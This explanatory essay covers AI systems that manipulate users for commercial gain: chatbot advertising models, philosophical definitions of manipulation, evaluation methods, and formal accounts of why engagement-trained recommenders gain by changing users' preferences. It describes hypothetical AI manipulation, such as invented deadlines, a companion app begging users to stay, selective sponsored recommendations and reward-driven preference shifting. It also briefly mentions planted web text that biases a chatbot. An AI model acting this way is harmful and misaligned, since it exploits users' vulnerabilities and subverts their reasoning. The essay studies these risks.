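# AI that manipulates people for commercial gain: how it arises, how to detect it and how to limit it

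## How companies earn money from what users do

Many AI systems earn money for their owners by affecting what people watch, believe or buy. A video service sells more advertising when its viewers stay longer, and the owner of a shopping assistant may collect a fee when a user places an order. Researchers and regulators worry that such systems will manipulate people, even if nobody at the company plans it. Manipulating people roughly means influencing them by bypassing their ability to reason. This worry first arose over search engines and social media feeds, which are free to use and funded by advertising. In the past few years, this business model has spread to AI chatbots.

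Suppose a person planning a holiday asks a chatbot which hotel to book, and one hotel chain pays the chatbot's owner a commission on every booking. If the chatbot recommends that chain, the person can't tell from the answer whether the hotel was the best match or the commission changed the recommendation. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something*, an early 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, uses nearly the same example.

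Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, offer a way to put the effect of such a payment in numbers. They take the probability that the system recommends a product, or that the user selects it, with the commercial arrangement in force, and subtract the probability without it:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u the user's preferences and c the situation, such as the conversation so far. The term do(π) means that someone has made the commercial intervention π, and do(∅) means that nobody has. If the chatbot names the hotel chain in 20 of 100 such conversations without the commission and in 35 of 100 with it, the influence is 15 percentage points. A positive number does not by itself mean harm. Qiu and Mei point out that a person with little time may welcome a system that brings up relevant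 products.

The hotel commission is hypothetical. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented assistant that openly auctions places inside the text of its answers. The advertisements on sale today look more like the sample in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), in which the chatbot gives recipes for a Mexican dinner party and a labelled advertisement for hot sauce appears beneath the answer.

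### From free service to sale

A free service first records what its users do. On a video site, these records cover clicks, watch time and return visits, which the industry collectively calls engagement. A chatbot's records contain more text and are often more intimate. *From chatbots to adbots* (November 2024), by the campaign group Privacy International, mentions users who ask about their health. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses ads for ChatGPT users based on the topic of the conversation, their past chats and their past interactions with ads. Users can turn off personalisation and delete their advertising data. During the test phase, OpenAI also kept ads out of conversations about health or politics and off accounts it believed belonged to under-18s.

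These records have value because software can learn patterns from them. In machine learning, engineers give a program, called a model, many examples instead of writing out the rules by hand. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user. It typically estimates how likely the user is to click on or keep watching each available video, post or product, and puts the items with the highest estimates at the top. A language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which enables it to write.

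Many systems are also trained with reinforcement learning. The model tries different outputs, receives a number called the reward for each, and shifts towards outputs that bring a higher reward. The reward might be based on clicks, minutes of viewing or thumbs-up ratings. Much of the concern about unplanned manipulation arises because engineers choose what the reward measures but do not decide in detail how the model increases it.

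ChatGPT uses language models to help choose advertisements as well as to write answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the process. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then looks up advertisements with similar embeddings. A language model trained for the task takes the conversation as input and proposes candidate advertisements. All of this runs separately from the system that writes the answer, so a failure in the advertising service does not delay the answer.

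The company then sells the advertising space in an auction just before the advertisement appears, using bids that advertisers entered ahead of time. Advertisers can pay per thousand showings (CPM, or cost per mille) or per click (CPC). Qiu and Mei describe OpenAI's auction as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by the estimated chance of a click. Suppose a meal-kit firm bids $2 a click and its advertisement has an estimated 3 clicks per 100 showings, while a supermarket bids $4 and has an estimated 1 click per 100. The meal-kit firm scores 6 cents a showing against the supermarket's 4, so it wins, and it pays only what it needs to match the supermarket's score, about $1.33 a click. The lower bid wins because people are more likely to click on that advertisement. An accurate estimate of what people will do is therefore worth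 money to whoever runs the auction.

The last step is to measure what users do after seeing an advertisement and use the results to improve targeting. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced per-click bidding and described new measurement tools in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). One tool, the pixel, is a snippet of code on the advertiser's website that reports when a visitor who clicked an advertisement goes on to buy something or sign up. Advertisers see only totals. OpenAI uses the signals to match advertisements to users better, and it expects to eventually let advertisers bid for the outcomes they care about most. Each of these changes ties OpenAI's income more closely to what users do, because users can be shown an advertisement without doing anything, but they must act to click on it and do much more to buy something.

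### Zuboff and surveillance capitalism

*The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), by Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, is the best-known critique of this cycle. In her account, Google found in the early 2000s that it was collecting more data about its users than it needed to improve its search engine. She calls this extra data "behavioural surplus". Google used it to predict which advertisements people would click, and sold advertising based on those predictions. Other companies copied the method, and competition for better predictions drove them to gather data about more and more parts of people's lives.

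Zuboff also argues that a company that sells predictions can improve them either by observing people more closely or by steering them towards the predicted behaviour. She holds that steering proved more profitable, so companies went from watching people to shaping what they do. The auction above shows the incentive she describes, but the evidence on how well companies can act on it through data-driven targeting is more mixed than her book suggests.

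The model spread because it brings in so much money. Google has taken in more than $1.6 trillion from advertising since 2001, according to Schneier on Security, and advertising typically makes up 80% to 90% of its revenue.

### Who, if anyone, intends it

Zuboff writes mostly about companies that act knowingly. Such a company could instruct the hotel chatbot to praise the paying chain and omit the merits of its rivals. Even without outside payment, it could have the chatbot favor the company's own products, which economists call self-preferencing.

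An outsider can also make a system work against its users without the owner's help. A seller might reword a product description, or plant text on a web page that a chatbot reads, so that the chatbot favours the seller's goods. The chatbot's owner gains nothing from this and may never find out.

Manipulation can also arise without anyone intending it. Suppose engineers train a shopping assistant by rewarding it for completed purchases. Over millions of conversations, phrases that make people anxious about missing a bargain bring in slightly more sales, so training makes those phrases more common, even though no engineer asked for pressure or coded it in.

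These cases call for different remedies. Qiu and Mei pair paid advertising with disclosure, self-preferencing with antitrust enforcement, and interference by outsiders with better platform security. None of these remedies fits an assistant that learned in training to pressure users to buy, because there is no payment to disclose and no intruder to shut out. Someone has to notice the pattern and then change what the training rewards. If managers learn what the assistant is doing, see the extra revenue and leave it running, what began as an accident starts to look deliberate.

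### How AI assistants earn money in December 2026

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Altman's remark and links the change of course to internal documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. By October more than 100,000 advertisers were using the system, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

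Revenue has grown quickly too. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported an annualised rate of $1 billion. In early December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). An annualised rate scales a short period up to a full year, and the $3 billion figure follows the Cyber Monday sales, so the year's actual revenue will be much lower.

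Other companies have made different choices. The entries dated May 2026 below come from Qiu and Mei's survey of official documentation, and the rest come from later announcements and press reports.

| Service | Commercial arrangement | Where ads appear | Use of conversations for ads | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Ads on the Free and Go tiers; dearer subscriptions without ads | Below the answer, labelled | Current topic, past chats and past ad interactions; users can limit this | August 2026 |
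| Copilot (Microsoft) | Ads | Below the answer, with a line explaining the link to the chat | The whole conversation in the session | May 2026 |
| AI Overviews (Google) | Ads from existing Search and Shopping campaigns | Above, below and, in some markets, within the AI-written overview | Google's existing auction signals | May 2026 |
| Meta AI | Shopping help; ads on Meta's other services | No paid placement in chats disclosed | May personalise ads across Meta's platforms | May 2026 |
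| Perplexity | Product search, with purchases inside the service in the US | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products | No sponsored listings | May 2026 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Subscriptions | Company promises none | None | May 2026 |
| Dots (OpenAI) | Part of paid ChatGPT plans | None on those plans | None on those plans | December 2026 |
| Muse (Meta) | Free tier, plus plans at $20 and $100 a month | Company says none | Company says none | September 2026 |

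A company can keep advertisements separate from an assistant's answers and still use the conversation to choose them. ChatGPT and Copilot both do this, using what a person has typed to decide which advertisement to show. Meta discloses no paid placement in Meta AI's chat, but what a person tells the assistant can shape the advertisements they later see on Meta's other services. OpenAI promises that chats stay private from advertisers, meaning that advertisers cannot read them, but its own software still processes them to select advertisements.

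In its advertising principles, OpenAI also promises not to let ads influence ChatGPT's answers and not to optimise for time spent in the service. Both promises concern how the company trains and runs its models, so users cannot check them from what they see on screen.

The visible boundary between advertisements and answers may also matter less as formats change. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. The main answer stays free of advertising, but in that second conversation the agent's replies are themselves advertising, and a label at the start is a weaker safeguard than a label beside each claim.

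Some AI agents can also buy things for users. An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks on a person's behalf and keeps working after the person closes the app. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists uses for its agents, called Dots, that include looking for a cheaper internet contract and, once the user approves, requesting a refund when the price of a television drops. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that US subscribers on the Plus and Pro plans can approve purchases by their Dots through ChatGPT Wallet. Such an agent narrows the options before the user sees any of them, so a commercial bias could keep some offers from the user entirely.

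Meta's Muse books travel, negotiates and pays with the user's card. According to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants it to earn money from transaction fees and subscriptions. Transaction fees don't come from advertisers, but Meta would still have an interest in what the user does, because it would earn the fee only when a purchase goes through. If some sellers paid higher fees than others, Meta would earn more when users bought from them, like the chatbot owner with the hotel commission.

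Meta also says that it keeps conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) calls this a policy rather than a property of the system, since Meta could still technically see what happens in a user's workspace. Meta plans to release a confidential version later this year that would prevent it from seeing this activity.

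## What counts as manipulation

Influence can change a person's beliefs, preferences or feelings as well as what they buy, and much of it is harmless or welcome. Manipulation is narrower, and people usually use the word as a criticism.

Most accounts start from the rough idea that manipulation bypasses a person's ability to reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a survey that the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, explains why this is hard to define exactly. A strict reading covers only such things as hypnosis and subliminal messages, and misses nagging and guilt trips because people can still reason about them. If manipulation is instead any influence other than an appeal to reasons, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing smartly for a date. Philosophers have therefore looked for a more precise account, but they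 disagree about whether the influence must be hidden, whether it must lead the person into error, or whether it is enough that the influencer does not care about giving good reasons.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as deliberate, covert influence on how a person decides, which works by finding a vulnerability in that person's decision-making and exploiting it. It counts an influence as covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The vulnerability may be common to nearly everyone, such as giving too much weight to the first number they see, or personal, such as money trouble.

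*Online Manipulation* (2019), a longer paper by the same three authors, explains that manipulation strictly requires only that the influence be hidden. Exploiting a vulnerability is the means of imposing that hidden influence, and targeting a particular person makes it more effective. One example is an advertisement that looks like a news article. Readers who mistake it for news judge it as news, and noticing the difference takes special vigilance.

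The main objection is that some manipulation happens in the open. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is too dangerous. Over a weekend he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. Her father hides nothing, yet Klenk and Barnhill both count this as manipulation.

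Susser and colleagues reply that a person who knows about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. If Janice could not resist the pressure, her father coerced her. If she could have resisted and didn't, she acted on bad reasons, but the decision was still hers. They also suspect that many open guilt trips are failed attempts at hidden ones.

This reply is consistent, but it has an odd result. If a car salesman plays on a customer's pride and the customer sees through it, the salesman has not manipulated anyone, even though he behaved exactly as he would with a customer who falls for it. Klenk fears that this view pushes policy towards teaching the public to spot tricks and away from restraining the people who use them. The longer paper by Susser and colleagues partly addresses this objection by concentrating on "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable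 person should expect to result in manipulation, whether or not they work every time.

### Faulty mental states

Noggle's own 1996 definition of manipulative action is "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate" the norms that govern them. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice at hand. In this version, whether an act is manipulative depends on the manipulator's own view of those norms. A shop assistant who wrongly tells a customer that a laptop is about to sell out is manipulating them if he knows the warehouse is full, but not if he sincerely believes what he says.

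This definition handles lies, false urgency and deliberately provoked jealousy, but it has trouble with plain pressure. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives the example of a husband who cooks badly and tells his wife to eat his food or he will hurt himself. She eats because his threat makes refusing worse for her, and she need not believe anything false to do so.

Noggle took up this problem in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) and again in a 2025 book. He argues that pressure works when people give in against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. He counts this as a mistake, like believing a falsehood, so he now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The claim about akrasia is the weak spot, because someone who clicks "accept" the tenth time a pop-up appears may have sensibly decided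 that stopping the interruptions matters more than the setting.

### Careless influence

Klenk puts the fault in how the influencer chooses a method. In his 2021 paper, a manipulator M acts manipulatively towards a person S if and only if:

- M aims for S to do, think or feel something by means of some method; and
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons S may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

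The second condition concerns the method, not whether the outcome is good. A salesman who believes a customer needs a new car can still manipulate her by flattering her into buying it without caring whether the flattery shows her why she needs it.

Klenk applies the idea to notifications from Headspace, a meditation app. On his account, the notifications are manipulative if the designers would have sent them to bring people back to the app even if the messages did nothing to show users why meditating is worthwhile. An investigator could look for evidence of this in design documents and test results, without having to establish what any user noticed.

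This definition can seem too broad. Few sellers choose their methods in order to reveal a buyer's reasons, so much of ordinary commerce would count as manipulation. Klenk accepts this and treats manipulation as a neutral term, leaving a separate moral theory to say which cases are wrong. Parents, for example, often steer small children without giving reasons and do nothing wrong. On this account, calling something manipulative doesn't settle whether anyone should object to it.

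### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Rational persuasion means openly offering a person reasons that they can evaluate. Susser and colleagues also count ordinary incentives as persuasion. A manager who wants her sales team to work late may argue that customers shop later in summer, or she may offer overtime pay. Either way, the staff can see what she is doing and refuse.

If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she may be coercing them. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one. It leaves the victim's reasoning intact and even relies on it, because a threat works only on someone who understands it, so people who give in to a threat can easily explain afterwards what they did and why.

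Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) classifies it as a special case of manipulation, as Susser and colleagues do. People can also manipulate others using only true statements. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep a friend from taking a flight talks about recent plane crashes.

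Nudging is harder to separate from manipulation. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing the financial incentives. Susser and colleagues think only some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label isn't, because it helps people think about what they eat. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria is plausibly manipulative, since it works through a bias that diners don't notice, although its benefits may justify it.

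Some unintended influence is unavoidable, but that does not justify exploiting it on purpose. Defenders of nudging point out that a cafeteria has to put its food in some order, and a feed likewise has to show one post first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passengers on a packed underground train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

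### Applying the idea to software

Each of these definitions describes a manipulator who intends, attempts or disregards something. It is hard to say this of software, such as the shopping assistant that learned to pressure customers although no engineer asked for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several responses. Philosophers could drop the need for intent, call such effects "manipulation-like", or blame designers for not taking enough care. The entry also reports Barnhill's more practical advice to worry less about the definition and identify the specific feature of an influence that people object to.

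Carroll and colleagues break manipulation into four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and look at how researchers might test for each one.

**Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by mapping how the system's actions lead to its reward and checking whether any of the paths involve changing the user. Finding such a path does not prove manipulation, because the system may have had too little data or training to discover it. Manipulation can also occur without this incentive, since a language model can learn manipulative language by imitating novels and web pages.

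**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They make no claim about consciousness or moral status, and they stress that designers remain responsible for what they build. The intent requirement is meant to separate a steady pattern from an accident. Without it, a system trying actions at random would count as manipulative the first time it happened to use a harmful trick.

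Henry Ashton, who co-wrote the paper, has proposed a test of intent modelled on criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it had other options, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. When the shopping assistant tells customers that an offer is about to end, it could have given other answers, and it benefits because each sale raises its reward. If it receives a record of every sale, it can also observe the result. Foresight is the hardest condition to establish, because a language model contains no readable list of its predictions.

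Experimenters can look for evidence of intent by changing the consequences of a system's actions and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Carroll and colleagues cite work that defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Engineers could, for example, retrain the shopping assistant on simulated customers who leave when hurried. If the assistant stops mentioning deadlines and finds another way to sell, this suggests that it had been mentioning them for their effect on customers. If it carries on as before, it may just be repeating human sales patter. Researchers have not agreed on how strong such evidence must be, so intent is a weak basis for a definition.

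**Covertness** is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. The simplest test is to ask people whether they are aware of this, but their answers may be wrong, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Researchers can instead measure how well people understand the system, for example by testing whether they can predict what it will do.

Carroll and colleagues lean towards making covertness a requirement. They hold that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. The case of Janice and her father is a problem for this view too. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) recommends that European lawmakers identify manipulative techniques by looking at incentives, intent and covertness. Because guilt trips can manipulate people without being covert, it treats covertness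 as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against relying on it in every case. Influence can also be covert without being manipulative. A spam filter changes what people read every day, mostly without their noticing, but few people would call that manipulation.

**Harm.** To measure harm, researchers compare how a person ended up with how they would have been otherwise. This baseline is hard to choose. The same person without the recommender system would be a better baseline than the person before they used it, since people change anyway and a news service is supposed to change what its readers believe. But "without the recommender system" could mean a feed in order of date, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and each would give a different result. People also disagree about which changes are bad, especially in politics.

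Manipulation does not clearly require harm, because some apparent manipulation does good. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ-donor forms, where far more people end up registered if being a donor is the default, because few bother to change it. (Their paper has "opt-in" and "opt-out" the wrong way round.) Harm is also not enough to make something manipulation, since honest advice can turn out badly.

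### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

The word "harm" is also used for two different things. A manipulated person may end up worse off, but even if they don't, they may have a complaint about how someone treated them. In a 2024 taxonomy of manipulation by AI, Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues argued that evaluators should look at the process as well as the results. At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues developed this into a testing method in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

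On one account, manipulation always involves process harm, because it tries to subvert a person's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. A chatbot that invents a deadline to rush a customer causes process harm even if the customer ignores it. It also causes outcome harm if the customer panics and buys an unsuitable phone.

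Process harm and outcome harm need different measurements. Akbulut and colleagues used a model's propensity, or how often it used manipulative tactics, as a proxy for process harm. Their proxy for outcome harm was efficacy, which is how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model, compared with people who only read information cards. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so a safety test that only counts suspicious phrases could misjudge how strongly a model affects people.

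Their efficacy measure counts every change of mind, including changes that came from good arguments, and the researchers could not ethically cause participants serious harm. The measure therefore shows how much people changed their minds, but not how much of that change was due to manipulation or whether it left them worse off.

### Five test cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same situations:

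- **Labelled advert.** A life insurer runs an advertisement, clearly marked as one, that shows a grieving family.
- **Donor default.** A government form registers adults as organ donors unless they tick a box to refuse.
- **Outrage feed.** A company trains a feed to increase clicks. The feed comes to rank angry posts highly, although no engineer chose this.
- **Pleading companion.** A companion app is a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner. When a user says goodbye, this one replies that it will be lonely and begs them to stay. Managers know that the reply keeps people online, and they have left it in.
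- **Selective chatbot.** On its owner's instructions, a chatbot recommends a sponsor's laptop. Everything it says is true, but it leaves out the short battery life and doesn't mention the payment.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Careless influence | Four axes | Process and outcome harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled advert | No; its purpose is plain | Yes, if it stirs up more fear than the risk deserves | Yes, if the insurer cared only that the picture sells | Clear incentive and intent; low covertness; harm depends on the purchase | Process harm if it exploits fear to cut thinking short; outcome harm if the policy is a bad buy |
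| Donor default | Plausibly, unless the form draws attention to the default | Probably not; officials want registrations, not mistakes | Yes; a default gives no reason to donate | No training incentive; officials' intent; some covertness; harm disputed | Neither, if it counts as a nudge and not as manipulation |
| Outrage feed | Hidden, but not manipulation while nobody intends it | Anger may be excessive, but nobody is attempting to cause it | Yes, on the company's part | Strong incentive; intent needs testing; high covertness; harm depends on the baseline | Process harm doubtful without a deliberate attempt; outcome harm possible |
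| Pleading companion | Yes, if the user takes the plea at face value | Yes; misplaced guilt, or staying against one's better judgement | Yes | Strong incentive; managers' intent; partial covertness; harm grows with time lost | Process harm; outcome harm if the user loses sleep or neglects friends |
| Selective chatbot | Yes | Yes; a false overall impression | Yes | Clear incentive and intent; high covertness; harm if a rival laptop suited the buyer better | Process harm; outcome harm if the buyer chooses worse or pays more |

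The selective chatbot is the only case that counts as manipulation under every definition. It meets Klenk's definition even though it gives the customer true facts that are reasons to buy the laptop, since the owner chose those facts because they sell. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk says a politician manipulates voters when she wins them over with good arguments for protecting the environment but cares nothing about the cause. A label disclosing the payment would make the chatbot's influence less hidden, but the customer still wouldn't learn about the battery.

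The labelled advert can change category even if its wording and pictures stay the same. Suppose the advertising system shows it to a woman because she has just told a chatbot that her father died. She can see from the label that it is an advertisement, but not why she is seeing it now. Susser and colleagues would have good grounds for calling that hidden influence.

Opinions differ most over the outrage feed, because people disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. Susser and colleagues say it does, because people expect circumstances to affect them in ways they don't notice but do not expect others to meddle secretly in their decisions. They would call the feed manipulative once managers learned what it was doing and kept it running for the clicks. Klenk gives an example that also casts doubt on the condition that manipulation must be hidden. Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes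 that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that provoke strong feelings, and she knows that the radicals she follows want to provoke her. She still comes away more resentful of the media and the left. If she has been manipulated, as Klenk thinks, explaining to users how a feed works will not always protect them.

The ride-hailing company Uber has used a tactic similar to the companion's plea. When drivers tried to log out, the app might tell them they were $10 away from making $330. Susser and colleagues describe such messages as attempts to exploit people's preoccupation with goals. Drivers could read the message, but they might not realise that the target was arbitrary and served to keep them driving. A companion app's user can likewise see the plea and miss the commercial reason for it.

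The four axes are the most useful of these tools for measurement, especially if researchers record process and outcome separately. A team can study what a feed's training rewards, what its users understand and how they change without first agreeing on what manipulation is. Those findings will not show whether the company did anything wrong. Klenk's definition is the best starting point for that judgement, because under it a company is responsible if it never asked how its system gets clicks, even if nobody planned the result. Since his definition also covers harmless influence, the second step is to ask, as Noggle does, whether the influence led people into a mistake, such as a false belief, a misplaced feeling or a choice against their own better judgement. By that combined standard, most people have little reason to complain about a donor default, but users of the pleading companion have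 good reason to complain about it.

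## Why a system rewarded for engagement gains by changing its users

A feed trained to increase clicks may get better at finding posts that people already want to read, or it may change people so that they click more often. Training rewards the extra clicks either way, so the system may have an incentive to influence its users.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised this worry in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, and several research groups have since worked out the details. The full argument has five premises:

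1. The system's reward depends on what its users do.
2. What users do depends on what they believe and want.
3. The items that the system shows can change what users believe and want.
4. Some users bring in more reward after such a change than before it.
5. With enough training, the system will find this out and act on it.

If all five are true, a system trained on engagement will push its users in whatever direction pays.

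### How secure the premises are

Engineers build these systems so that the reward depends on what users do. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) describes clicks and likes as the typical basis for the reward.

Users' behaviour depends partly on things the system does not record. In one thought experiment, two students join a news service, see the same three articles about student politics and click on all of them. One cares about politics, while the other recognises friends in the cover photos. The service now holds identical records for both students, but if it next recommends an article on federal politics, the one who cares about politics is more likely to click. Any accurate account of what they click on next has to include their interests, even though the service never observes them.

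There is also evidence that recommendations can change people. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changes to a recommender algorithm affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, cite the illusory truth effect, in which people who have already seen a fake news story tend to rate it as more accurate. The size of such effects matters because a system that can barely change people has little to gain from doing so, and may do better by serving the tastes they already have. Field experiments on real feeds try to measure how large the effects are.

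*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests that if a system makes users more emotional, it may be easier to predict what they will click on, which allows a higher click rate. Predictability alone is not enough, because someone who ignores every post is perfectly predictable but produces no engagement. The change has to make clicks more likely, for instance by turning a mild interest in several topics into a strong interest in one.

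A system can also gain without changing anyone's mind, because its output affects who keeps using it. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and put off moderates. The outlet's recommender then appears to perform better, because the readers who remain are the ones it suits. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that a system's outputs cause in its incoming data, whether the users have changed or different people now use the service. Such a shift can be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data because drivers who hear it avoid the crash.

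The first three premises are therefore fairly safe, at least if the third claims only that some influence occurs. The last two depend on how much a particular change in users increases the system's reward, how soon it does so, and what kind of training the system receives.

### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

Researchers look for possible incentives by drawing causal influence diagrams, which have three kinds of node. A square marks a decision the system makes, a circle marks some other variable in the world, and a diamond marks a reward. An arrow pointing to a decision means that the system has the information from the first node when it decides. Any other arrow means that the first node affects the second.

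Kasirzadeh and Evans draw a recommender over three steps. At each step the diagram has a recommendation A, a record S of recent recommendations and clicks, the user's hidden interests θ, and a reward R, which the system works out by comparing one record with the next. Among the routes from the first recommendation to a reward are these two:

A₁ → S₂ → R₁

A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂

A recommendation can lead to a reward by two routes. In the one the engineers intended, the system recommends an article, the user clicks on it, and the recorded click brings a reward. In the other, the article changes the user's interests, which affects whether they click on the next article and bring a later reward. For example, an article about a burglary might leave a reader more worried about crime, and so more likely to click on another article about crime.

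*Agent Incentives* (Tom Everitt and colleagues, 2021) calls the lower route an instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive on a variable, such as the user's opinion, if controlling that variable is a means of getting reward. The paper proves that if no path in the diagram runs from a decision through the variable to a reward, no system that fits the diagram can have the incentive. If such a path exists, at least one system that fits the diagram has the incentive, but others may not. Whether a given feed has it depends on quantities the diagram doesn't show, such as how far one article moves a reader.

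The test also depends on the accuracy of the diagram. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* warns that one variable may act as a proxy for another. A system with no incentive to control opinion might still have an incentive to control something closely tied to it, and would then make much the same choices. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives an example involving a recommender and a person's opinion before and after seeing its content. On one plausible interpretation of the set-up, the recommender adapts its behaviour to changes in how people respond to the content, which amounts to influencing them in a goal-directed way. The paper concludes that the example casts doubt on the reliability of reading incentives off diagrams.

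### Bob and the conspiracy theories

To calculate when influencing users increases reward, we need a numerical model as well as a diagram of arrows. The usual model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function R that scores every step. Because R is fixed, the model cannot represent a user whose tastes change.

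Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend it to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩

The new element, Θ, is the set of "cognitive states" the person might be in. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects the person's judgements, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. R is now a family of reward functions, one for each θ, and T gives the probability of the next θ along with the next state. The person can therefore give a high score today to a recommendation they would have scored low last year.

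A recommender that counts clicks as they arrive takes each score from the user as they are at that moment. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting total the real-time reward. Over a horizon of H steps, meaning the number of steps that the system optimises for, it is:

U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed over t = 0, …, H − 1

Their main example concerns a user called Bob. At each step, the system can push conspiracy theories at him or do nothing. A push makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him go back to his original self. The original Bob scores a push at −100 and doing nothing at +10. Bob the conspiracy theorist scores a push at +100 and doing nothing at −100. (The scores for doing nothing come from a mathematically identical example in the paper's appendix.)

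Suppose the system pushes at every one of H steps. It loses 100 points on the first push, because the original Bob is still judging. It gains 100 on every later push, because by then he has changed. The total is 100H − 200, compared with 10H for never pushing.

| Horizon (steps) | Never push | Always push | Always push, scored by the original Bob throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
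| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 | −500 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

Compared with not pushing, the first push loses the system 110 points and each later push gains it 90, so the system is ahead from the third step onwards. The original Bob would object more with every step, but his scores don't count towards the total after the first step.

A training procedure that counts clicks adds them up however much the user has changed, so the incentive to change Bob exists whether or not the change is good for him. Because Bob ends up satisfied, the system may have served him well, but that conclusion assumes that points from the two Bobs measure the same thing and that it makes sense to add them. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

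We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is bad. In the appendix example, an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired woman called Diana to exercise. She dislikes the nudges until she gets moving, and then wants more of them. All the numbers are the same as in Bob's case, but many people would be happy to have such a trainer.

### The theorem on long horizons

Bob's numbers are invented, but the pattern holds more widely. Carroll and colleagues prove it for a simple class of cases in which the user has two possible cognitive states, the original θ₀ and an influenced θ′. These cases have finitely many states and actions, and nothing in them happens by chance. The user reaches θ′ only if the system takes a particular influencing action, and can never return to θ₀.

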